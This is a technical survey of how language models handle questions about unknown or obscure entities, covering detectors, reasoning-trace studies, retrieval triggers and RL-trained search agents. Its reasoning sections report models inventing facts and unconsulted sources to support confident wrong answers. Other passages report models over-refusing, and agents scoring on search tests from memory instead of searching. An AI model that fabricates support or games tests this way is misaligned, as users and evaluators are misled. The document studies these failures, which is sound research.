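AUROC does not depend on how common unknown entities are, but the share of alarms that are right does. Suppose that 5% of the queries to a chatbot concern entities the model doesn't know. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For 10,000 queries, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 450 | 50 | 500 |
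| Known entity | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

The detector raises 1,400 alarms, and 450 of them are right:

450 / (450 + 950) ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of flagged queries are about entities the model knows, because queries about known entities are much more common. The detector is still informative, since a flagged query is more than six times as likely as the average query to be about an unknown entity, and fewer than 1% of unflagged queries are about one.

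Test sets usually contain a much larger share of unknown entities. A quarter of the names in Brzezinka's comparison were invented, and at that share, 75% of the same detector's alarms would be right. The five models that Aijaz and colleagues tested did not know 67–93% of the facts from Arabic Wikipedia, depending on the model and language, so 95–99% of the alarms would be right there. A developer can't expect these figures to hold for a chatbot whose users mostly ask about famous people.

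A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms. If the detector caught only 60% of the unknown entities but wrongly flagged just 1% of the known ones, 300 of its 395 alarms (76%) would be correct, but it would miss 200 unknown entities instead of 50. The stricter threshold would be a good choice if each alarm led to a refusal, since every false alarm would withhold an answer the model could have given. If an alarm only started a quick search, the looser threshold might be better.

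## Reasoning longer before answering

When a check suggests that a model may not know an entity, the system can let the model reason before deciding whether to refuse or search. Many models can write a *reasoning trace*, a passage of working that comes before the reply, and developers often let users choose how much effort goes into it. Reasoning clearly helps with a maths problem, where each step builds on the one before. Its benefit is less obvious for a question like "Where was Leo Barnhorst born?", which has no steps to work through. The extra text might lead the model to recall a birthplace it has stored, answer that it doesn't know, or settle on a guess.

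### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, measured how often each happens. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, and ran two tests on each:

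- **Storage.** The model sees the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words. It then either continues the text or answers a question about what comes next. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the graded answers are right in either version.
- **Recall.** The model sees no passage and gets four questions. Two ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at that club. The fact counts as known only if more than half of the answers are right for each of the four.

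Models answered each question eight times. If a model completes the passage correctly but names the right band in only three of its eight answers, it has stored the fact but cannot reliably recall it. The storage test always ran without reasoning so that the model could not work out the fact from other facts.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it.

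Calderon and colleagues found that the difficulty with rare facts was mostly in recalling them rather than storing them. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

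The definitions account for some of the gap between storage and recall, because one success is enough to show storage while recall requires four. The passage might also help a model guess, although the facts were chosen to be hard to guess. Every fact came from Wikipedia, so the 95% figure does not apply to more obscure entities, such as a lower-league goalkeeper without a Wikipedia page.

Even so, the result matters for detection because frontier models could recall 10–20% of the facts only by reasoning. A probe trained on labels from answers given without reasoning would learn to classify those facts as unknown, and a system that used the probe to decide when to refuse would withhold answers that the model could have found.

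### How extra text helps

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with such simple questions. (Two of the researchers also worked on the storage study, so the papers are not fully independent.) They used models that can switch reasoning on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, the models reached correct answers that they almost never reached with it off, even over many attempts. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a question into parts was probably not the main reason it helped.

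One possible reason is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer allows more computation. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which asks for simple facts about entities. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which shows that the length of the filler mattered.

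Normal reasoning scored about 28% and 57% on the same two sets, so filler seems to account for most of the gain when the model answers once. Filler fell further short of normal reasoning when a question counted as solved if any of many samples was right. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

The content of the trace also helps, because related facts can prime the answer. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from the trace, removed the statement that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. It again named Birendra. When given meaningless filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

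On both question sets, the short lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. A model that has stored several facts about an entity can therefore use some of them to recall another. If it has stored none, it can only start from facts it makes up.

### Invented facts in the trace

To see what happens when the intermediate facts are false, Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check each fact in 100 traces per question. They then compared traces with no false facts to traces with at least one.

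| Question set | Right answers when all facts in the trace were correct | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Models probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers on hard questions, which would exaggerate these gaps. When the researchers compared traces for the same question, those with false facts still did worse, but the difference looked much smaller. This comparison does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the researchers did not insert false facts into good traces, and a trace that has already gone wrong may produce both kinds of error.

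False facts in a reasoning trace can still serve as a warning sign. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that keeping only traces that recalled facts and got all of them right would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. About two-thirds of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and about half on EntityQuestions comes from requiring the trace to contain any facts at all.

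The drawback of using this method to check what a model knows is that it relies on web search to verify the intermediate facts, and a system with web search could often look up the answer instead. The researchers see it mainly as a guide for training, where developers could reward reasoning traces that recall correct facts.

Rewarding only the final answer can have the opposite effect. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that up to 55% of the sentences in traces that reached a right answer were hallucinated, depending on the model. Models then memorised such sentences during further training. On 39 questions where the options included the true statement, one pass through the data reduced the number of times a model chose it from 27 to 15, and increased the number of times it chose the hallucination from 8 to 14. A model that has memorised a hallucination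 may later repeat it consistently enough to pass a check that compares several answers.

### Evidence that longer reasoning can make things worse

The studies so far mostly measured whether a model could find the right answer, so they provide little evidence about whether it abstains when it can't. Calderon and colleagues, for example, left refusals out of their scores. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They asked 14 models factual questions without search and varied how long each model reasoned. They told most of the models to answer only when sure.

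Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy by much, and it often increased the number of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning trace grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rise was 9 points for GPT-5 and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers instead fell, by 4.4 points on SimpleQA and 8 points on another set.

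These changes came mainly from the models switching between abstaining and answering. In 95% of the cases where gpt-oss-20b gave a new wrong answer on SimpleQA at high effort, it had abstained at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained instead 93% of the time and answered correctly 7% of the time.

The traces give some idea of how a guess can turn into a more confident answer. In one, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then referred to a CV and an online list of fellows, neither of which it could open, and expressed fairly high confidence in 2005, which was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar with a question about a bail bond. With a budget of 256 tokens, it reached the limit and answered that it didn't know. With 512, it wrote that it seemed to be getting confirmation, though it had no search tool,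 and gave a false figure.

Zhao and colleagues also found that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. They take this as a sign of confirmation bias, but the evidence is weak because a guess made after the same number of tokens comes proportionally earlier in a longer trace.

Turning reasoning on had a different effect from making it longer. The next table shows SimpleQA results without reasoning and with a small amount of it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

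| Model | Right answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Share of attempts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 95% → 90% |

GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more questions, but about the same share of its attempted answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B gave no more right answers, but it abstained on most of the questions it had previously got wrong.

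A little reasoning halved the number of wrong answers GPT-5-mini gave. With ten times as much reasoning, the number rose again, but it was probably still lower than with no reasoning.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training a model to reason, rather than letting it reason for longer. They compared two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the non-reasoning models they were built from. On questions that a model should not answer definitively, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. Their reasoning traces often expressed doubt that was missing from their final answers.

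Most of these questions have little to do with obscure names. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't state the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no agreed answer. A model could be bad at noticing a missing weight but good at noticing an unfamiliar name, so the 24% figure is only indirect evidence of how well models recognize unfamiliar entities.

The likely cause does apply to entities, though. Kirichenko and colleagues separately tested models saved at different stages of training and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewards answers a program can verify as correct. If that training never rewards "I don't know", it encourages a model to answer even when it is uncertain. Different rewards may avoid this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention on questions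 with missing information when training favours efficient reasoning.

### More recent models

Most of the models in these 2025 comparisons are now more than a year old. GPT-5-mini came out in August 2025 and Grok-3 mini earlier that year. Tests from 2026 cover newer models, but few vary how much the models reason when answering questions about entities.

*HalluHard* (2026) measured the share of claims that were false when models answered legal questions and cited cases without web search. For GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, the rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same period, stayed between 45% and 46% at all three settings tested. Longer reasoning also led both models to make more claims, so each reply could contain more false claims even at a similar rate.

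A smaller test in the same paper deals more directly with obscure entities. It covers little-known artworks, research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and invented works of both kinds. Models abstained more often on the invented works than on the obscure real ones. This may be because a few mentions in training make a name just familiar enough to encourage a guess. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, especially on the obscure works. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

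The best figures for the leading models of late 2026 come from Artificial Analysis's general knowledge test. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77% of questions correctly at high effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the maximum. Its net scores of 64, 65 and 67 imply that it got about 12–13% wrong at every setting. With more effort, it answered slightly more questions correctly, with no visible rise in wrong answers. On an earlier version of the test, described by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra also scored almost the same at two high settings, 44 and 43.

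Gemini 4 Carbon is an exception, with a higher hallucination rate at high effort (11%) than at medium effort (4%). More reasoning may have made it guess more often, as it did with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without its accuracy at medium effort, we can't tell whether the extra attempts also produced enough right answers to be worth it.

*HalluWorld* (2026) found that reasoning effort had little effect on error rates, which stayed at about 5% for GPT-5.5 and 7–8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the paper's questions are about an artificial grid world, so they don't test recall of stored facts.

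### Does it depend on whether the fact is stored?

One possible explanation for these results is that reasoning helps when a model has stored the fact and produces plausible inventions when it hasn't. The first part of this explanation has good support. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models designed for reasoning had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts that failed the storage test, and some of those may have been lucky guesses or stored facts that the test missed.

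There is also a mathematical reason to expect a limit. Zhao and colleagues treat an obscure fact as one of m equally likely answers, which nobody could infer from anything else. Reasoning without tools can only rework what the model already contains, so it can't add information about which answer is right. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m

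Here I is the amount of information the trained model holds about the right answer. For the birthday of someone the model has never read about, I is 0 and there are 365 possible dates, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%, however long the model reasons. This bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. The formula counts an abstention as an error, so it limits accuracy but doesn't predict whether the model will invent a date or abstain.

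The second half of the explanation fails for that reason. Qwen3-8B seems to have stored few of the facts in SimpleQA, since reasoning didn't raise its accuracy, yet reasoning cut its wrong answers from 77% to 30%. Although gpt-oss-20b guessed more on SimpleQA as it reasoned longer, Jung and Gonen found that it made up dates for invented events less often at medium reasoning effort than at low (38% against 56% of the replies it finished).

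The evidence suggests that longer reasoning affects accuracy and willingness to answer separately. A model's stored knowledge limits how many correct answers reasoning can add. When the model lacks a fact, whether it answers depends on how it was trained to handle uncertainty, and this can differ between models or between effort settings of the same model.

A direct test would first sort facts by whether a model has stored them, then count invented answers and abstentions in each group at several levels of reasoning effort. Calderon and colleagues sorted facts this way but left out abstentions, while Zhao and colleagues counted abstentions but did not test whether the model had stored the facts.

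### Reasoning about whether to answer

In all these experiments, the model reasons in order to answer the question. It could instead spend the same effort on deciding whether it should answer. For a question about where Roman Lewandowicz was born, such a step might go like this:

1. List what the model recalls about this person, without trying to answer the question.
2. Cross out anything that the name or the question would suggest by itself, such as "Polish" or "footballer".
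3. Check whether the remaining details could belong to someone with a similar name, such as Robert Lewandowski.
4. Decide whether they support an answer to this particular question. If not, search or abstain.

The last step matters because a model can recognise a name, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Andrej Karpathy's, and still lack the requested fact.

In SELF-FAMILIARITY, a model explains a name and then tries to guess the name from its explanation. This method separated known from unknown concepts well, but its tests used small models that were not built for reasoning. Asking whether an entity exists before asking for a description also looks promising. In Jung and Gonen's tests, gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort accepted only 4% of invented entities as real, but described 58% of them when asked what they were. Kirichenko and colleagues improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning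 models by telling them when not to answer.

They also tried judging the whole trace instead of only the final answer. This caught more expressions of doubt, but it also flagged more questions that the model should have answered, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to keep questioning itself. Doubt in a trace is therefore not a reliable sign that the model lacks knowledge, unless there is some way to distinguish real uncertainty from habitual self-questioning.

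None of these studies compared reasoning about the answer with reasoning about whether the model knows enough to give one. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same number of tokens for both kinds of reasoning, test them on famous, obscure and invented entities, and count false refusals as well as fabricated answers. A model could go wrong when checking its knowledge in the same way as in ordinary reasoning, because a model that can imagine consulting a CV can also invent the details it claims to recall.

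## Deciding when to look an entity up

If a model may lack facts about an entity, software can fetch documents about it and add them to the prompt. Researchers call this *retrieval*. The documents can come from a web search or a fixed collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia. *Adaptive retrieval* does this only for some questions, so it needs a trigger, a rule for when to search. The trigger can depend on how famous the entity is, how often its name appears in the training text, or how uncertain the model seems. Developers can also train the model to decide when to search.

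### Why not search every time?

Searching takes time, and the model then has more text to process. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that adding a retrieved paragraph almost doubled the response time of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

A search can also lead the model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without one. Mallen and colleagues asked GPT-3 roughly 14,000 questions about entities, many of them obscure, with and without the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph.

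| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

The retrieved paragraph turned a wrong answer right on 17% of the questions and a right answer wrong on 10%. It contained the right answer in 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second, so most of the harm came from poor search results. A perfect trigger would have searched only where it helped, raising accuracy from 41% to 51%.

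A poor search result can look relevant. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes distracting passages as related to the question but irrelevant to its answer, and notes that different passages mislead different models. If someone asks where Leo Barnhorst was born, an article that gives another basketball player's birthplace could mislead a model.

Small models can do worse even with good documents. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) took questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly by itself. Accuracy on these fell by 51.2 percentage points with ordinary search results and by 41.6 points with ideal ones. Any change to the prompt can only lower a score that starts at 100%, so these figures probably exaggerate the harm. On the questions the model had got wrong, ordinary search results raised accuracy by 8.0 points. Since the model had got 81.5%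 of the questions wrong, the net effect of always searching was

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points

At these rates, always searching pays off only when the model lacks the answer to more than about 86% of the questions.

The instructions given with retrieved documents also affect whether retrieval helps. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model scored about six points higher with no documents than with normal search results. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents but "Not enough information" with them. The prompt had told it to answer only from the documents, and it followed this instruction so strictly that it abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages. A less strict instruction might have let it answer from its training.

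Stronger models can also score lower with search. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-chat on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The model gave the exact expected answer to 37.7% of questions without search and 19.8% with OpenAI's web search tool. Min and colleagues suggest that the search results were noisy. However, exact matching also penalises right answers that are worded differently. On a second question set, GPT-5-chat did slightly worse with web search under exact matching but slightly better when partial matches counted.

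*Over-searching* means searching when it doesn't improve the answer, and *under-searching* means answering without enough evidence. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Over-searching was more common in complex reasoning models and in systems that write research reports, and it grew as a conversation went on.

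### Page views

Mallen and colleagues used an entity's monthly Wikipedia page views to decide when to search. If the page views are below a threshold, the system searches. Otherwise, the model answers from memory. They set a separate threshold for each of 16 question types, choosing the value that gave the best accuracy on a set of practice questions.

Separate thresholds help because popularity matters more for some facts than for others. Models were much more likely to name the right director for a popular film than for an obscure one. Accuracy was high regardless of popularity for questions about which country something is in, probably because models could often guess the country from the name.

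The best version of adaptive retrieval combined search with background paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote from memory. It answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. With another search method, GPT-3 needed to search for only 40% of the questions. Adaptive retrieval cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half, but by only 15% on a question set with few popular entities. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters benefited much less because they stored so little knowledge that they needed to search for almost every question.

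Mozafari and colleagues found that page views rank obscure entities poorly, but a search trigger only has to separate fairly famous entities from the rest. A worse error occurs when a film becomes popular after the model's training cutoff, because its high page views stop the system from searching.

Shared names cause a similar error. If the software doesn't work out which Abe Lincoln the user means, it uses the president's page views for a question about the musician. A threshold also doesn't show which facts a model has learned about a famous entity. Setting a separate threshold for each type of question corrects for this only on average.

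### Counts in the training text

A trigger can instead count how often a name appears in the training text. Mallen and colleagues decided against this, partly because matching names to entities across billions of tokens takes a huge amount of computation. Searchable indexes have since made it much faster to count exact names. QuCo-RAG, the system that Min and colleagues built, takes milliseconds to count a name in the roughly 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2, an open model. It makes two checks:

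1. **Before the answer.** A program finds the names in the question and averages their counts. If the average is below 1,000, the system searches for documents using the question.
2. **After each sentence.** A small language model extracts each claim as two names and a relation, such as a director, "mother" and the mother's name. If the two names never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training text, the system searches for the first name and the relation, then rewrites the sentence.

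Min and colleagues give the example "Who is the mother of the director of film Polish-Russian War?" The film's title is rare, so the system searches and the model correctly names the director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then makes up a name for his mother, "Anna Żuławski". Because the two names never appear together, the system searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and finds the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

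QuCo-RAG was tested on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, using OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 28.5% of questions correctly without search, 28.9% with one search per question and 41.7% with QuCo-RAG. Across all three models and both datasets, QuCo-RAG scored 5.3 to 12.0 percentage points higher than the best competing method.

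More searching explains only part of this gain. QuCo-RAG averaged 2.5 searches per question in the test with the 13-billion-parameter model. A system that searched after every sentence averaged 4.4 and answered only 28.8% of questions correctly.

The check before the answer comes closest to testing whether the model knows the entity. When the system used only this check with the 7-billion-parameter model, it searched for about three-quarters of the questions. Its accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 23.7% when it searched for all of them. Skipping some searches also saved time.

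Averaging can hide a rare name. If a question contains one name that appears a million times and another that appears ten times, the average is about 500,000, so the first check does not start a search. Using the lowest count instead changed accuracy by less than half a point, because the second check often caught what the first one missed.

The second check has a larger gap. Min and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the hallucinated sentences in 200 wrong answers from each question set, and the check had flagged only about half of those sentences. In most of the sentences it missed, the two names appeared together in the training text, but not in the relation the model claimed. For example, the model might claim that an actress is a director's mother when their names appear together because she starred in his film. Requiring the whole claim to appear as a phrase as well raised the detection rate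 to 77–81% but increased the number of searches by 39–51%.

Different forms of a name cause false alarms, because a text may link someone to "New York City" but never to "NYC". Min and colleagues accept these errors because an unnecessary search usually does less harm than a missed hallucination.

Outsiders can rarely use this trigger properly with commercial models, because most developers keep their training text private. Min and colleagues substituted OLMo-2's training text. With GPT-5-chat, QuCo-RAG scored 59.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 48.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 51.0% and 42.9% for the best alternatives. The substitute seems to work because large collections of web text overlap heavily. But these questions are about entities in Wikipedia, which almost any large collection would cover. A small company might be absent from OLMo-2's text but common in another developer's data, or the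 reverse. The index takes up about 28 terabytes of disk, although searching it doesn't require a graphics processor.

### Uncertainty while writing

Several earlier systems use signs of uncertainty as the model writes to decide when to search. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) introduced FLARE, which drafts the next sentence and searches if any token in it has a low probability. *Self-RAG* (2023) trained a model to write special tokens that signal when it needs to search and whether the results support its answer. *Mitigating Entity-Level Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced DRAD, which detects likely hallucinations as the model writes and corrects them using retrieved text.

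*To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (Dhole, 2025) compared several measures of uncertainty as triggers for searching, using questions with long answers. Some of them cut the number of searches by almost half, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

However, a model can invent a name with high confidence. In the *Polish-Russian War* example, a similar trigger called DRAGIN did not flag a made-up director, Igor Maslennikov. It then searched for his mother, so the search was based on the mistake. Min and colleagues also looked at the entities for which search matters most, using 180 questions whose names did not appear in OLMo-2's training text. The 7-billion-parameter model got 12.8% of these right without search, 11.1% with FLARE, which relies on token probabilities, and 22.8% with QuCo-RAG.

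Some commercial services withhold token probabilities. A familiarity probe can trigger a search before the model writes anything, but it needs access to the model's activations.

### Training a model to decide

A *search agent* is a model that can search several times before answering, choosing at each step whether to search again. Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and behaviour that earns higher rewards becomes more likely.

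If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model tends to search too much. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) found that after 50 training steps, the model searched in nearly every attempt. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty for each search made the model skip searches it needed too, and training collapsed after about 250 steps.

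SAAS, their alternative, penalises only searches that seem unnecessary. For each training question, the model makes several attempts with search turned off and several with it turned on. The results determine the penalty:

- **At least two attempts are right without search.** The model probably doesn't need to search, so every search has a penalty.
- **No attempts are right without search, but some are right with it.** The model needs to search. The penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number used in a successful attempt. If successful attempts used two, three and four searches, the first two are free.
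- **Any other result.** It is unclear whether the model needs to search, so there is no penalty.

The penalties apply only when the final answer is completely correct, and they start only after accuracy has stopped improving. SAAS repeats the comparison throughout training because the model changes. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Two lucky guesses can still make a question look as if it needs no search.

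Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, instead compare what the model believes with what it does. Before each step, they ask the model separately whether it can answer confidently, given the question and everything it has found so far. They then calculate

b = P(Yes) − P(No)

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, b is 0.4, so the model believes it can answer. If it searches anyway, the step counts as over-searching. If b is negative but the model answers, the step counts as under-searching. The reward for the whole attempt is

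reward = correct × (1 + 0.1 × share of steps that match the belief)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with three matching steps out of four earns 1.075, and a wrong answer earns nothing, however consistent the steps were. When Qi and colleagues rewarded consistency in wrong attempts too, the model searched less and its accuracy fell.

MetaRAG also suggests "search" or "answer" at random before each step and has the model assess the suggestion before choosing. The belief question is needed only during training, so it doesn't slow down the finished system.

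Both teams trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and tested them on the same seven question sets, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table compares their methods with two earlier training methods. HiPRAG uses other language models to judge whether each search was necessary, and GiGPO estimates how much each step contributed to the result.

| Tests by | Method | Accuracy, 3B | Searches per question, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Searches per question, 7B |
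|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| Tang and colleagues | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| Qi and colleagues | HiPRAG | 36.6% | 1.75 | 42.9% | 2.17 |
| Qi and colleagues | GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 | 43.9% | 1.25 |
| Qi and colleagues | MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 | 45.4% | 1.74 |

The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable because Tang and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, while Qi and colleagues required an exact match. This helps explain why HiPRAG's scores differ between them.

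SAAS used 40% fewer searches than HiPRAG on the smaller model and 56% fewer on the larger one, with similar average accuracy. On PopQA, the entity questions that Mallen and colleagues created, SAAS scored 47.4% on the larger model with an average of 1.01 searches per question, while HiPRAG scored 46.8% with 2.03. But on Natural Questions, which consists of questions that people typed into Google, SAAS scored 47.8% and HiPRAG 56.0%. SAAS averaged only 0.74 searches per question there, so it was probably under-searching. SAAS also over-searched, using search on 46% of the questions that the larger model could answer without it, compared with 100% for HiPRAG.

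In its tests, MetaRAG was more accurate than HiPRAG and GiGPO, and it searched less than HiPRAG but more than GiGPO. When Qi and colleagues removed the reward for matching the belief, the smaller model's accuracy hardly changed (41.9%), but its searches rose from 1.60 to 2.14 per question. The reward therefore seems to reduce searches rather than improve answers.

MetaRAG relies on the model's report of whether it can answer, and such reports are often wrong about obscure entities. Qi and colleagues used token probabilities to measure the model's underlying ability to tell which maths, science and trivia questions it could answer, and found that training raised the AUROC only from 0.595 to 0.602. The method works anyway, perhaps because it is easier for a model to judge whether retrieved text contains an answer than to judge its own memory.

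### What to do with the search results

A search agent also has to decide how much to trust what it finds. Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KbSD*, divide questions into four cases:

| | Retrieved evidence is sufficient | Retrieved evidence is not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge is reliable | Combine the two | Answer from its own knowledge |
| Model's own knowledge is not reliable | Answer from the evidence | Decline to answer |

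To assess the model's own knowledge, Feng and colleagues sample several answers without search and count that knowledge as reliable if at least 60% are right. They count the evidence as sufficient if the search results score at least 0.5 for quality. The model can judge the evidence only after searching, so the table mainly helps it decide what to do after a search. It has to decide whether to search based only on its own knowledge.

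During training, a copy of the model receives a hint about which case applies and writes out its reasoning. The original model learns to reproduce this reasoning without the hint, so it gets guidance at every token instead of a single reward at the end.

Feng and colleagues tested KbSD on nine question sets, again using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They measured an "unreliability rate":

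unreliability = 1 − (F1 + refusal rate)

F1 measures how closely an answer's words match the expected answer. Compared with KbPO, the average rate fell from 64.3% to 47.6% on the smaller model and from 58.0% to 41.2% on the larger one. KbPO is an earlier method that uses the same four cases but does not guide the reasoning.

As on PhantomBench, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question. The main results don't separate correct answers from refusals, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from refusing more often. They also don't show whether KbSD reduces the number of searches. In one example, the model made ten searches to find out which navy a submarine belonged to, although the question mentioned the Royal Australian Navy.

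### Search tests that models can pass from memory

An agent can score well on a search test without being good at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how recent models did on four difficult agent tests when they had no tools. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. Across 24 combinations of model and test, the models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions, with an average of 38.9%. One of the four tests consists of expert-level academic questions, which depend less on search, but models still solved 20.4% to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, which was designed to require long web searches.

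Agents also guided their searches with their own guesses. In more than half of their queries, the key information first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, they used it less than a third of the time.

LiveBrowseComp is a new test that makes answering from memory much harder, because each of its 335 questions depends on a little-known fact published in the 90 days before the test was built. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. People using web search solved about the same share of both tests (31% and 30%), so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research. The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 was the best open model on BrowseComp, with 68.0% to DeepSeek v3.2's 51.4%, but it scored 33.9% on LiveBrowseComp,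 behind DeepSeek v3.2.

Another experiment removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool in place. Six models that had solved an average of 26.1% of the questions from memory solved only 6.2% under these conditions. In Feng and colleagues' terms, a model with reliable knowledge should answer from memory when the evidence is insufficient, and these models mostly failed to do so. But some of the original answers were probably lucky guesses, since a question counted as solved if one attempt in four was right. When a search finds nothing to support a guess, giving no answer can be better, though this test counts that as a failure.

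## What a search can and cannot establish about an entity

A search for an entity returns a list of pages or records that contain the name. The model or the software still has to work out whether they concern the right entity and whether they answer the question. For an invented name like Roman Lewandowicz, the list may be empty, and the model or the software has to interpret that result too.

### An existence check, step by step

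Suppose a user asks where the musician Abe Lincoln was born. A careful check has five steps:

1. **Pick out the name.** The program extracts "Abe Lincoln" and keeps the word "musician" with it, because nothing else in the question separates him from the president.
2. **List other forms of the name.** Sources may use initials, a full first name or another spelling. "Abraham Lincoln" is a reasonable variant, but it will mostly bring up the president.
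3. **Query an index or registry.** The program can search the whole web or a specialised source. A catalogue of recordings would suit this question better, since few presidents appear in one.
4. **Decide whether each hit is the same entity.** A biography that mentions the White House is about someone else. The credits of an old record that list Abe Lincoln as a player are probably about the right man.
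5. **Decide whether the hit supports the requested fact.** The record credits are evidence that the musician existed, but they don't give his birthplace.

At this point the program should report that it found the musician but not his birthplace. It should not combine the two hits by using the credits to confirm that he exists and then taking "Kentucky" from the president's biography.

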